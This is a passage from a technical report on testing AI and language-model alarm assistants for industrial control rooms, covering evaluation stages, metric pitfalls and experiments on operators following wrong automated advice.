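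A second task was to control two small heaters while a fan cooled one of them. GPT-3.5's average error was about three times that of a conventional controller in simulation, and about a third larger than the controller's on the real equipment. There, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute part of this delay to the heaters, which kept changing while the model worked, causing conflicting information and more retries. An alarm assistant has the same problem during an upset, so its draft should show when its readings were taken.

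OperAItor applies the method to a simulated reactor and distillation column. Without intervention, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With automatic checks, agents based on GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B reduced this to between 5 and 8. For Llama 3.2 3B, fixed rules reduced the number of stops from 13 to 7. Vyas and Mercangöz found that no single action they evaluated could have prevented a stop in four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, so 5 stops is a good result.

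The conditions were favourable, though, because the simulated plant paused while the language model worked, and the check by simulation used an exact copy of the plant, including the fault. The number of stops also does not measure how well a fault was diagnosed, as the simple script in Alhazmi's study showed.

### How far results from weaker models still hold

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o are several generations behind the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The main reasoning model in Alhazmi's study, for example, was strong at diagnosis.

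However, a control room may not be able to use the strongest models. Mermer and colleagues want their assistant to run on a network without an internet connection, and Al Lar Ma can run on a laptop with an open-weight model, which users can download and run themselves. The results for small models are still relevant to such installations, and OperAItor suggests that fixed rules help the weakest small models most. EPRI Journal reports that open-weight models are catching up with the strongest models but advises utilities to test them on their own tasks.

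Some of the failures also depend little on how strong the model is. No model can distinguish a stuck valve from a blocked strainer if the readings are the same for both. A stronger model may flag insufficient evidence more often, but its wrong drafts are likely to be more persuasive. A plant that upgrades its model therefore still needs to look up the tags, count the alarms and label the procedure versions.

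## Testing the tool on past and simulated upsets

Engineers can measure how often a tool is right before any operator relies on it. The cheapest way is to test it on old records. They can then use a simulator to test it on faults the plant has never had, and live data to test it on the plant as it is now. If the results are good, the plant can release the tool on a small scale. All four stages test only the tool, so engineers need a different kind of test to find out whether operators catch its remaining errors.

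### Four stages

| Stage | What engineers measure | Example of a pass | What the stage cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past upsets | Upsets found, false warnings, wrong causes, warning time | Better than the existing alarms on all upsets of the latest year | Faults the plant has never had |
| Simulated faults | The same, plus the response to failed sensors, double faults and unfamiliar faults | No harmful advice in 200 runs | Noise and odd behaviour that the simulator lacks |
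| Shadow mode | False warnings per week, delays, gaps in the data | At most two false warnings a week for three months | Detection of rare upsets, effect on operators |
| Limited release | Wrong or late advice on the screen, breakdowns | No harmful advice in six months | Performance on other units and in rare upsets |

The limits in the table are only examples. Each plant should set its own before the test begins, because people may be tempted to move the limits afterwards to fit the results. In his 2023 report on the Australian grid project, Kelly warns that developers often apply machine learning without knowing how well the existing system performs. A plant should therefore run the same tests on its present alarms and on a simple rule, such as "warn when the level rises faster than one point a minute".

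In a replay, software feeds the tool old measurements and alarms in their original order. The tool must not see anything written after the moment being replayed. If an operator wrote in a shift note two hours after the upset that a blocked strainer caused it, a language model that retrieves the note will name the right cause without diagnosing the upset. The replay should also use the procedures and alarm limits that applied on the day. A replay can't show whether a different response would have worked, because the data only record how the plant reacted to what the operators did.

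A simulator can show what would happen if operators responded differently. Engineers can also use it to create faults, such as a stuck valve that shows as open or a frozen sensor, or two faults at once.

In shadow mode, the tool runs on live data while its output stays hidden from operators. This exposes problems that don't show up in a tidied archive, such as a data feed that stops every night during a backup. Shadow mode measures false warnings much faster than missed upsets. A tool that gives ten false warnings a week will give about 40 in a month, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 30%. But an upset that happens once a year on average has a 78% chance of not happening during a three-month trial.

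Reviewers also need to check each warning that seems false. Suppose the tool predicts a high tank level, and an operator who has noticed the same trend cuts the inflow. The alarm never sounds, so an automatic score counts the warning as false. The problem is worse in a limited release, where operators act on the warnings, and a very good tool could appear to produce almost only false ones.

A limited release shows the tool's output on one console, for a few alarms with mild consequences, while the ordinary alarm list stays unchanged. An engineer should read everything the tool displayed, not just the cases operators complain about, because operators can't report wrong advice they followed without noticing it was wrong.

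### Splitting the records and labelling them

For the replay, engineers should train the tool on older records, test it on newer ones, and keep all the data from one upset on the same side of the split. Neighbouring measurements are nearly identical, so splitting single rows at random puts near-copies of the test data from each upset into the training data. A faulty test run of the Tennessee Eastman process usually contains 800 faulty samples, all from one fault. A random split might put 640 of them in the training data and 160 in the test data, and a tool could score well by memorising the run. The same doubt would apply to the 93% accuracy of the Australian grid prototype if its 16 incident alarms came from incidents that also supplied training alarms.

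*AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a benchmark for water-quality monitoring, split its data by date to test whether models could recognise attacks. The test period contained normal operation and one kind of attack, in which old readings replace live ones. No model beat a program that always answered "normal". Two models gave that answer every time, so they missed every attack while classifying about 87% of windows correctly, as calculated from the benchmark's score. Two other detectors gave false alarms in 2.2% and 6.0% of cases and also found no attacks. The test was narrow because it covered only one kind of attack, but a random split could have hidden the failure.

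Someone also has to decide what counts as an upset and when it began. *3W Dataset 2.0.0* (Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Brazilian oil company Petrobras labels records from its offshore wells. One expert marks the normal period, the transition and the established fault. A committee then reviews the labels, and a curator approves the final version. Disagreement about the start most affects the measured lead time. If one expert puts the start at 14:00, when the pressure began to fall, and another at 14:12, when production suffered, a warning at 14:05 is five minutes late by the first label and seven minutes early by the second.

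Two experts should therefore label a sample independently, without seeing the tool's output, and engineers should score the tool against both sets of labels. If scores vary more between experts than between tools, the test can't show which tool is better. Labels also become outdated as the grid changes, so Kelly expects staff to keep adding and correcting them.

### What to count

Most of the usual measures are simple ratios:

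- The detection rate is the share of real upsets for which the tool gave a warning.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of normal periods in which it gave one anyway.
- Precision is the share of all warnings that were right.
- Lead time is the interval between a correct warning and the upset, or the alarm it predicts.

Operators mainly experience precision, which depends heavily on how rare upsets are. A week has 1,008 ten-minute windows. Suppose one of them holds a real upset, and a predictor has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. On average it gives 0.9 true warnings a week and 1,007 × 0.01, or about 10, false ones. Its precision is

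0.9 / (0.9 + 10.07) = 8%.

| False-alarm rate | False warnings per week | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 47% |
| 0.09% | 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

The false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.09% for half of the warnings to be right. Better detection hardly helps, because at a false-alarm rate of 1%, only 9% of warnings would be right even if the predictor caught every upset.

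A precision of 8% may be acceptable if there are only eleven warnings a week, each takes a minute to check, and a missed upset stops the plant. But a plant that installs 50 such predictors on one console gets about 500 false warnings a week, or three an hour. That is half the six alarms an hour that plants commonly treat as acceptable, and real alarms add to it.

### Why lead time alone proves little

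A lead time reported without a false-alarm rate is also weak evidence that a tool can predict upsets. A program could ignore the plant data and issue a warning at the start of each ten-minute window with a 10% chance. It would give at least one warning in the hour before 47% of upsets, with the first coming 38 minutes ahead on average, but it would also give about 100 false warnings a week. Honeywell reported an average lead time of five to ten minutes without a false-alarm rate, though that figure may still reflect a real ability to predict upsets.

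The choice of cases can also inflate an average. *From Alert Floods to Precedence Forests* (2026) tests a tool on 25 failures in company IT systems and reports a mean lead time of 25.1 hours, but this mean covers only the 20 failures that the tool diagnosed fully or partly. Counting the other five as zero would lower it to about 20 hours. Each lead time also starts at the earliest point at which a language model produced its best diagnosis, which the evaluators could identify afterwards but an administrator reading the alerts as they arrived could not.

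A more useful measure for a control room is the share of all upsets that the tool correctly warned about early enough for operators to act. If operators need eight minutes and the tool correctly warned about 12 of 20 upsets at least that far ahead, the share is 60%. The plant should report this figure with the number of false warnings per week.

### Confidence and the option not to answer

Testers need many cases to check a tool's calibration, the match between its stated confidence and its accuracy. If the tool marks 50 diagnoses "80%", from 34 to 46 of them can be right even when the calibration is good. Testers also need to count abstentions, the cases where the tool gives no diagnosis because the evidence is weak, since a tool can look accurate by avoiding hard cases. A tool that answers 60 of 100 alarm floods and gets 95% of those right has correctly diagnosed 57 of the 100.

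Engineers can use conformal prediction to set the limit for abstaining. *Addressing Uncertainty in Online Alarm Flood Classification Using Conformal Prediction* (Manca, Kunze and Fay, 2024) applies this method to alarm floods. In a simple version, engineers take 19 labelled floods that they did not use for training. For each flood, they calculate how poorly the classifier's answer fits the true cause, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave that cause. They use the 18th smallest value as the limit. For a new flood, the tool lists every cause whose value is within the limit. If the new flood comes from the same range of situations as the others, the list contains the true cause at least 90% of the time.

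The tool can present a list with one cause to the operator as a diagnosis, but a long list is a reason to abstain. The 90% figure is an average over all floods, so results for one rare fault can be much worse. The figure also no longer holds when a new kind of fault appears or the plant changes.

### Scoring summaries and recommendations

Before reading the tool's summary of a replayed upset, experts list what an operator needed to know, then count what the summary omits. To count unsupported statements, they split the summary into single claims and look for each one in the measurements, alarms or documents. Both counts are necessary because a tool can avoid unsupported statements by writing almost nothing. Omissions that could have changed the operator's response should be counted separately from missing minor details.

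Language models can write a different draft each time, so engineers should run every case several times and report the worst result as well as the average. Someone other than the tool's builders should ask the test questions. Kelly describes a language-model prototype from the Australian project that answered a limited set of prepared prompts accurately but would not have answered freely typed questions as accurately.

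For recommendations, a single accuracy figure can favour the more dangerous tool. Suppose two tools each advise on 200 replayed and simulated upsets:

| | Useful steps | Useless steps | Harmful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 180 | 20 | 0 |
| Tool B | 190 | 6 | 4 |

Tool B is right more often than Tool A, but one in fifty of its recommendations is harmful. A recommendation is harmful if following it would move the plant closer to a trip, weaken a protection or use up the time available for the right response. A pointless check that takes six of the operator's eight minutes therefore counts as harmful. Tool A made no harmful recommendations in 200 independent cases, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

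### Tennessee Eastman and its limits

Many published scores come from the Tennessee Eastman simulation, which Downs and Vogel introduced in 1993. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) still describes the dataset as ideal for benchmarking. It is free, has 20 well-known faults, and lets researchers compare methods on the same data.

However, its usual test runs contain far too many faulty samples to represent a working plant. According to *Learning the Non-linearity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), each run lasts 48 hours, and the fault begins after eight. That gives 160 normal samples and 800 faulty ones, so a program that always reports a fault is right 83% of the time. The predictor from the worked example, with 90% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate, would flag 720 faulty samples and one or two normal ones. Its precision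 would be 99.8%, compared with 8% in the plant that has one upset a week. A confidence figure calibrated on these runs would similarly overstate the chance of a real upset when shown to an operator in that plant.

Researchers also commonly leave out faults 3, 9 and 15. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) excludes them on the grounds that they barely change the data. That is a fair reason to exclude them when comparing algorithms, but a plant would still have these faults. A detector that catches 95% of the other 17 faults and none of these three would catch 81% of all 20.

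The simulated data are also cleaner than real data. Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues (2025), in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, report that advanced methods gave excellent results on Tennessee Eastman but very poor ones in preliminary tests on a real distillation column. The team ran 119 experiments on the column, a glass laboratory plant with a two-litre vessel. They caused faults deliberately and paired most of the faulty runs with fault-free ones. The resulting labels are much better than those most factories have, but they cover only faults that the team thought of. BASF has released data from an industrial process, but *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026) notes that these data have far fewer annotations.

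Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on records from a real test facility cooled by liquid sodium. He added artificial disturbances that imitate attacks to normal data from both, and allowed each detector a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On the simulator, the classical statistical methods caught every case of six of the seven disturbances. On the real data, detection rates fell unevenly, and neural networks did worst. The detectors ranked similarly on both datasets. A simulator may therefore help a plant choose between tools, but the plant can't use it to predict how many upsets the chosen tool will catch. Even the ranking may not carry over, because an earlier comparison that Blakely cites, by Hartung and colleagues, tested 30 methods on Tennessee Eastman and two pilot plants and found that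 no method was consistently best.

Scoring rules can inflate results further. Under "point adjustment", for years the default in this field, a detector that flags one moment of a long fault gets credit for the whole fault. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) shows that random warnings can score 0.89 out of 1 under this rule. Newer measures resist random guessing when researchers report a single run, but some fail when researchers publish the best of many runs. On one popular measure, the best of 41 random attempts scored within 10% of the best real detector on 98% of the test series. Measures based on precision held up much better. A buyer should therefore ask how many versions of a tool the supplier tried on the test data before choosing the one it advertises.

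Field results tend to be realistic but based on few cases. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) tested a method on production data collected after its training data, as a plant should. The method caught eight of ten out-of-control cases, but with so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

### Upsets too rare for an average

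Rare upsets barely affect an average taken over all the cases in Petrobras's 3W dataset. The dataset contains 1,119 real cases from 42 wells over 12 years. Normal operation makes up 594 of them, and the other 525 each show one of nine kinds of trouble. Unstable flow accounts for 343 of the 525. Only 14 show ice-like hydrates forming in a production line, which can cause an expensive blockage. The three rarest kinds of trouble have 11, 6 and 4 cases.

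Suppose a tool misses every case of these four kinds and catches everything else. Its detection rate is 490 out of 525, or 93%, but the average of the rates for the nine kinds is only 56%. The second figure is more informative, but when a fault has only four cases, one miss changes its rate by 25 percentage points. For the most serious upsets, it is better to list every case, with what the tool displayed and when, than to rely on a rate.

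Vargas and colleagues fill the gaps with 1,089 simulated cases and 20 hand-drawn by experts. These cases help with training but are weak evidence in a test. The simulations use a model of a single well, contain no noise or frozen sensors, and represent a growing hydrate blockage as a valve that closes at a steady rate. The experts drew only patterns they already knew. A tool that recognises all these cases may still miss a real blockage that develops unevenly while one sensor is frozen.

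### Drift and changes to the plant

Test results apply to the plant as it was when the data were recorded. Later data may drift, which means they change gradually in a way that makes the tool less accurate. Drift is sometimes easy to notice, as when deposits build up in a heat exchanger, its outlet temperature creeps upwards, and the tool's false warnings rise from ten a week to fifteen and then thirty. If false warnings arise independently at an average of ten a week, a week with 17 or more should happen only about once in 37 weeks, so two such weeks in a row are a good reason to investigate.

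Drift in the other direction is more dangerous because the tool gives no warning. A tool that retrains itself every month on recent data can learn to treat the dirty heat exchanger as normal and stop warning about it. Replaying the same past upsets may not reveal this, because the tool can still detect a sudden fault while missing the slow one. Engineers can instead track how many readings fall outside the range of the original training data and how often the tool abstains. They can also add a known disturbance to recent normal data, much as Blakely did, and check whether a hidden copy of the tool still detects it.

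Some changes are abrupt, such as a plant's switch to another product. Islam and Carden (2026), in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained one model on three product grades of the Tennessee Eastman process and compared it with a separate model for each grade. The shared model had learned such a wide range of normal behaviour that it missed 77.8% of the deviations in a stress test, while the separate models caught them all. But the deviations were recordings of the plant moving between grades, so the separate models would presumably also give a warning at every planned change unless the tool took it into account. Their warning limits would also be impractical, because Islam and Carden set each one so that 5% of normal samples exceed it. At one sample every three minutes, that means about 24 false warnings a day.

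A new valve, a different raw material or a changed alarm limit can invalidate earlier test results, just as a new product grade can. If engineers replace the outlet valve on tank T-12 with a faster one, earlier tests no longer show that the tool can diagnose a stuck valve there, even if the software is unchanged. The plant should store each test result with the date, the software version and the equipment it depends on. When that equipment changes, the tool should return to shadow mode for the affected alarms until it passes the tests again.

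## How operators respond to machine advice in experiments

Even a tool that does well in tests will give some wrong advice, and the operator has to notice it. Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias, the mistakes that come from relying too much on a machine. An operator makes a commission error by following wrong advice, such as having tank T-12's outlet valve taken apart when the fault is a blocked strainer. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not report it, such as an alarm that its summary left out. Even correct advice can do harm if operators stop working out for themselves what the process is doing, because they then lose the situation awareness they need when the tool fails.

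### Four levels of support in a simulated plant

Researchers tried several kinds of support on the formaldehyde plant simulator, including the influence-diagram tool. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, compared four groups, each with one more kind of support than the group before. Most of the 92 participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. They watched a five-minute video and had 30 to 45 minutes of training, according to Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*. The analysis covers 87 of them.

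| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI advice | People analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms in white | Paper | No | 22 |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No | 23 |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No | 21 |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes | 21 |

Everyone handled the same three faults in the same order. The first two were the tank faults described earlier, a failed pressure controller and then a failed nitrogen supply. The third affected product cooling and set off an alarm flood. Nobody could repair it from the control room, so the task was to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator dealt with it.

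In the two tank faults, operators with AI advice (Group 4) took manual control and restored the pressure sooner than Group 3, with p-values below 0.001 in both cases. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the support had no effect.) Both times were measured from the start of the fault, and the tool reported faults early, so part of the gain may come from the earlier warning rather than from the advice on what to do. Several other improvements largely reflect the same gain in speed. Group 4 had fewer alarms, and its better "overall performance" is a grading of the recovery times.

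The share of people who failed did not change significantly in either tank fault. In the first, nearly everyone succeeded with any kind of support, so there was almost no room for improvement. In the second, Group 4 had milder consequences (p = 0.004), such as less air getting into the tank.

In the alarm flood, the only significant difference between Groups 3 and 4 was that people with AI advice acknowledged more alarms. Their error rate (p = 0.176) and the consequences (p = 0.276) were not significantly better, and they tended to keep the reactor running for a shorter time (p = 0.06). The experiment cannot show whether AI advice stops working when many alarms arrive quickly, because the flood always came last, its fault could not be fixed from the control room, and the tool used a smaller model for it than for the tank. With only 21 people in each group, a test would also miss a tool that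 cut the failure rate from 50% to 25% more than half the time.

### How firm the group differences are

The coloured alarm list seemed to help during the alarm flood. Group 2 made fewer errors than Group 1 (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor going longer (p = 0.002). Amazu and colleagues label the second measure "response time" and so treat the longer time as a drawback, but for this fault they define it as survival time, so longer is better. The two results support each other less than they appear to, because both depend on whether and when the reactor overheated.

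A larger concern is that the three comparisons between neighbouring groups involve 96 tests, and the paper mentions no correction for this. If none of the support had any effect, about five of the 96 would still give a p-value below 0.05. There are 25, so chance cannot explain them all. A strict correction, which divides 0.05 by 96, lowers the threshold to about 0.0005. Eight results meet this threshold, all from adding AI advice in the two tank faults. The lower error rate with coloured alarms does not meet it. That is also the only significant result among nine tests of error rates, and nine independent tests would produce at least one by chance 37% of the time. The correction is stricter than necessary when many measures overlap, but the benefit of prioritisation in the flood needs a second experiment before a plant relies on it.

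The accuracy figures deserve even less weight, because the team filled six missing values with zeros. "Accuracy" in the paper is the squared difference between a participant's setting and the recommended one, so those zeros count as perfect scores.

The team did not test AI advice directly against coloured alarms with paper procedures, which may have been the best arrangement for the flood. Two statistical models of the same data also rank the groups differently. A Bayesian network puts the chance of success in the flood at 22%, 52%, 36% and 31% for Groups 1 to 4, and a logistic regression puts it at 31%, 38%, 43% and 45%. Group 4, which had the AI advice, is third in the Bayesian network and first in the regression. The regression appears to treat the group number as a quantity from 1 to 4, which favours a steady rise from group to group whether or not there was one, so its ranking is weak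 evidence that AI advice helped.

The experiment's published design includes no deliberately wrong advice to test whether people would reject it. The experiment measures how much a mostly correct tool speeds people up, but it provides little evidence about what they would do when the tool was wrong.

### Workload and situation awareness

Two other papers, apparently drawing on the same experiment, compare only the people with and without AI advice. In the 48-person trial, Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report a lower workload with the tool, as measured by NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar burdens. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same for 47 people. The participants seem to overlap, so the two papers probably report a single finding rather than a replication.

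Results for situation awareness depended on how the team measured it. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the ten items of SART, a questionnaire that participants filled in after each fault. But the people with AI advice scored significantly lower overall on SPAM, in which a supervisor asks three questions while the fault is still in progress and scores each answer from 1 to 5.

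The comparison is not entirely fair, because the supervisors asked the two groups different questions. They asked people without AI advice which of two alarms to verify first and why, then why an alarm had sounded and what they meant to do. They asked people with AI advice what the AI system was about, then what it had suggested and whether the suggestion was clear. A lower score could reflect the different questions rather than a poorer understanding of the plant.

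Only the third question, which asked what would now change in the system and why, was worded the same for everyone. This seems to be the question that Mietkiewicz and colleagues call "intervention", on which the AI group also scored significantly lower, so the wording can't explain the whole difference. But the supervisors who scored the answers could see which kind of support each person had, and this may have influenced them.

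Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract that situation awareness increased, but warn in their introduction that the tool may reduce it. The finding of lower workload is therefore firmer than the finding on situation awareness. A loss of situation awareness is plausible but not established by these data. A person who can follow a short list of steps has less reason to work out why the pressure is falling.

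People's opinions of the support also did not match how fast they worked. Group 2, which had coloured alarms and a paper booklet, rated its procedures as slightly more helpful, on average, than the other groups rated theirs.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

To study commission errors, experimenters have to give operators wrong advice on purpose. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated space capsule life-support system, which resembles a small process plant and controls oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When something fails, a master alarm sounds, and the operator has to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair. Each reading appears only after a click and disappears after ten seconds, so the software recorded which readings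 each operator looked at before ordering a repair.

The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group worked without help. The second received an automatic diagnosis, and the third received a diagnosis with a list of recommended actions. The fourth group's aid also carried out the actions once the participant approved them. These three aids correspond to the grades "diagnose", "recommend" and "act after approval".

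Participants trained for a day, passed a test, and returned for five blocks of 40 minutes. They worked by hand in the first and last blocks and with their aid in the middle three. The trainers told them the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and they should check its diagnoses. The aid was right 18 times in a row, then wrong on the next fault, at the end of the fourth block.

| Support | Wrong diagnosis on the critical fault |
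|---|---|
| None | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 |
| Actions carried out after approval | 5 of 14 |

The readings clearly contradicted the aid, but 18 of the 42 people who had one (43%) followed it. Without an aid, 13 of 14 people solved the same fault. The differences between the three aids are well within what chance would produce in groups of this size.

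While the aids were right, they helped. People with an aid diagnosed practically all ordinary faults correctly, compared with 91% in the manual group, and they kept the oxygen level within its limits better. These figures allow a rough estimate of when an aid does more good than harm. If a share *q* of its diagnoses is wrong, people with it make the wrong diagnosis in about 0.43*q* of all cases. People without it do so in 0.09(1 − *q*) + 0.07*q*. The two are equal at

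*q* = 0.09 / 0.45 = 0.20.

By this count, an aid reduces wrong diagnoses as long as it is wrong less than one time in five. The estimate is crude, since people would presumably check more carefully if every fifth diagnosis were wrong. It also gives all mistakes equal weight, although in a plant one wrong repair that everyone believes in can do more harm than several that someone soon corrects.

The fourth group also gained less from practice. By the last block, people who had planned or carried out the actions themselves controlled a faulty system by hand much better than in the first block, while those whose aid had done this for them did slightly worse. Their ability to diagnose faults had not suffered, so over a few hours they lost skill only in the work the aid had taken over.

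### Looking at the evidence without weighing it

Of the 18 people who made a commission error by following the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The other 7 had skipped at least one necessary reading, so failure to check accounts for fewer than half the cases.

People who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, evidently because something did not fit. Those who missed it still checked the readings at their usual pace, but no longer compared what they saw with what the aid had told them.

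In a second experiment, with 88 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven people accepted the diagnosis. Six had not looked at all the readings. Of the five who had, three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, although the flow on the screen had been much lower. A fourth could not recall how two readings compared. Only the fifth knew that the evidence contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway, and he could not give a clear reason.

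Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Faulty memory could also explain it, because people who have just committed to a diagnosis may remember the readings as supporting it. But only 4 of the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked, and the first experiment found the same inattention by measuring timing, which doesn't rely on memory.

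Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed wrong advice had opened all the evidence against it. This is a problem for any plant that treats a record of opened screens as proof that the operator checked the advice. An operator could open the flow trend for T-12, see that the outflow has not risen, and still confirm that the valve is working.

Participants were most likely to leave difficult checks incomplete. They viewed 98% of the necessary readings when two were enough, but completed only 91% of the steps when they also had to act on the system and watch the result. The group whose aid carried out the actions was the most likely to omit such tests. In a control room, similar checks include moving a valve slightly to see whether the flow responds and sending someone to look.

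These experiments cover only commission errors, because the master alarm signaled every fault and participants never had to notice a problem that the aid had failed to report. An operator who relies on a summary of an alarm flood must also notice problems that the summary omits.

### What an earlier mistake by the aid changes

The second experiment also tested whether people check better after seeing the aid fail. All 88 participants used the aid that acts after approval. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, everyone received the critical diagnosis.

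| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 followed it | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Participants who had seen one failure made far fewer commission errors, but the numbers are small. The published test gives a p-value of about 0.02, and a standard correction for small samples raises it to about 0.05. Those who had seen a failure also viewed 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others. This difference is easier to trust because it draws on every fault in the two groups with long sessions.

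After the early failure, participants' trust in the aid fell sharply, then recovered slowly over the following correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed thorough to the end. Plant managers who ask operators how much they trust a tool may therefore learn little about how carefully the operators check it.

The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference between 5 and 20 cases, although people were expected to grow careless the longer the tool worked well. With 22 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect, and 20 cases is little experience compared with a year of shifts.

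The rate of commission errors also varies widely between experiments. It was 43% in the first experiment and 20% in the comparable groups of the second, where participants had an extra day of practice. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar tasks that found rates of 21% and 75%. A plant therefore can't use any single figure to predict what share of wrong advice its own operators would follow.

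### Does a recommendation mislead more than a diagnosis?

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. A higher degree of automation improved performance while the automation worked, and tended to reduce workload. It also reduced situation awareness and made people perform worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when a tool went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, which for an alarm tool is the step from "diagnose" to "recommend".

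Jamieson and Skraaning challenged this in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They studied licensed operators in a realistic nuclear simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the prediction. The disagreement matters to a plant because the meta-analysis drew largely on simpler laboratory tasks, while Jamieson and Skraaning's operators and simulator were much closer to a real control room.

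Results also differ between individual experiments. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots flew through icing with one of two aids. One identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. Both helped when they were right. When they were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, and the recommendations did more harm than the diagnosis alone. In Rovira and colleagues' study of military-style command decisions, wrong advice also did the most harm when it named one best choice. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with the life-support simulator, people spent more time checking when the aid would act by itself unless they stopped it. But that aid always waited a fixed time for a veto, so they could use the interval to check.

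The experiment by Manzey and colleagues does not settle whether recommending an action is riskier than giving a diagnosis alone. All three of their aids gave the same wrong diagnosis, so the experiment did not test a correct diagnosis followed by a bad recommendation. It is reasonable to treat a recommendation as riskier, because it adds a second thing that can be wrong. But 6 of 14 people followed a wrong diagnosis that came with no recommendation, so leaving out the suggested action gives little protection by itself.

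### From students to licensed crews

The experiments may well overstate how often crews would follow wrong advice, because an engineering student with a day of practice on a simulated space capsule is a poor substitute for an operator with ten years on the same unit. Experienced operators know how their plant normally behaves, so they should notice sooner when a reading does not fit. They also answer for the result, and colleagues may question their decisions, while a student's mistake can damage only a simulated system.

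Other differences work in the opposite direction. The students had been told to expect errors, had just practised the checks and met several faults an hour. An operator may get good advice from a tool for months and then face its first serious error during a night shift. Manzey and colleagues warn that their laboratory study allowed only a few hours for effects that take months or years to develop in practice, and that they may have underestimated the loss of manual skill.

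Professionals can make the same kinds of error, though perhaps less often. The pilots in the icing study followed wrong advice even though they could feel through the aircraft that it did not fit. In another simulator study that Manzey and colleagues cite, pilots looked at the display of their flight computer's mode and still misjudged the mode, like the students who looked at a low flow and remembered a normal one. A third study found that expert pilots gave more attention to the relevant signs when something had failed, and that those who did made better decisions.

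Pilots are not process operators, however, and even research on nuclear support tools often uses students. Abbas and colleagues report that a tool for choosing the right procedure cut errors and decision time by a quarter each, but its 32 users were graduate students. Jamieson and Skraaning's study used licensed operators, the most relevant group, but its results are disputed. The evidence shows that a plant cannot assume its operators will catch wrong advice, but it is too weak to estimate how much they will miss.

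### Very little evidence on language models

The aids in these older experiments displayed fixed diagnoses or short lists of steps. None was a language model, which writes a new explanation for each case and answers questions. The experiments therefore cannot show whether such explanations and answers lead operators to check the plant more or less closely.

Studies with language models have mostly left out the operator. Alhazmi's models and those in OperAItor acted on simulated plants with nobody at the console. The suppliers and grid researchers with assistants already available or in trials, including Honeywell, Emerson and EPRI, describe warning times, features and users' impressions. None of the accounts cited so far reports how often operators in a working control room accepted wrong advice from a current language model, or what they looked at before accepting it.

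## Designing the operator's check

People in the experiments followed wrong advice even after opening the readings that contradicted it. A plant therefore needs more than a confirmation button and a rule that operators must check the advice. A real check must meet five conditions, and engineers can turn each into a question to answer for every type of alarm before installing the tool.

| Condition | Design question |
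|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Which reading could show that the suggestion is wrong, even if the tool's own data are false? |
| Enough time | Can the operator get that reading and still act before the trip? |
| Competence | Could the operator on shift diagnose this fault without the tool? |
| Authority to refuse | Can the operator reject the suggestion alone, and as easily as accept it? |
| A safe course | What happens to the plant if the operator refuses or does not answer? |

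Independence applies to people as well as instruments. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes how a consultancy decides whether an operator's response to an alarm counts as a protection layer. The consultancy does not rely on an operator to correct an upset that the same operator caused, because the fatigue, distraction or faulty instruction behind the first mistake may still be there. When an operator has caused the upset, it makes sense for a colleague to check the tool's advice.

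Operators' own competence matters because it gives them something to compare the advice with. In an experiment on classifying videos, *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) found that people's unaided skill at the task significantly affected how often they accepted both right and wrong recommendations.

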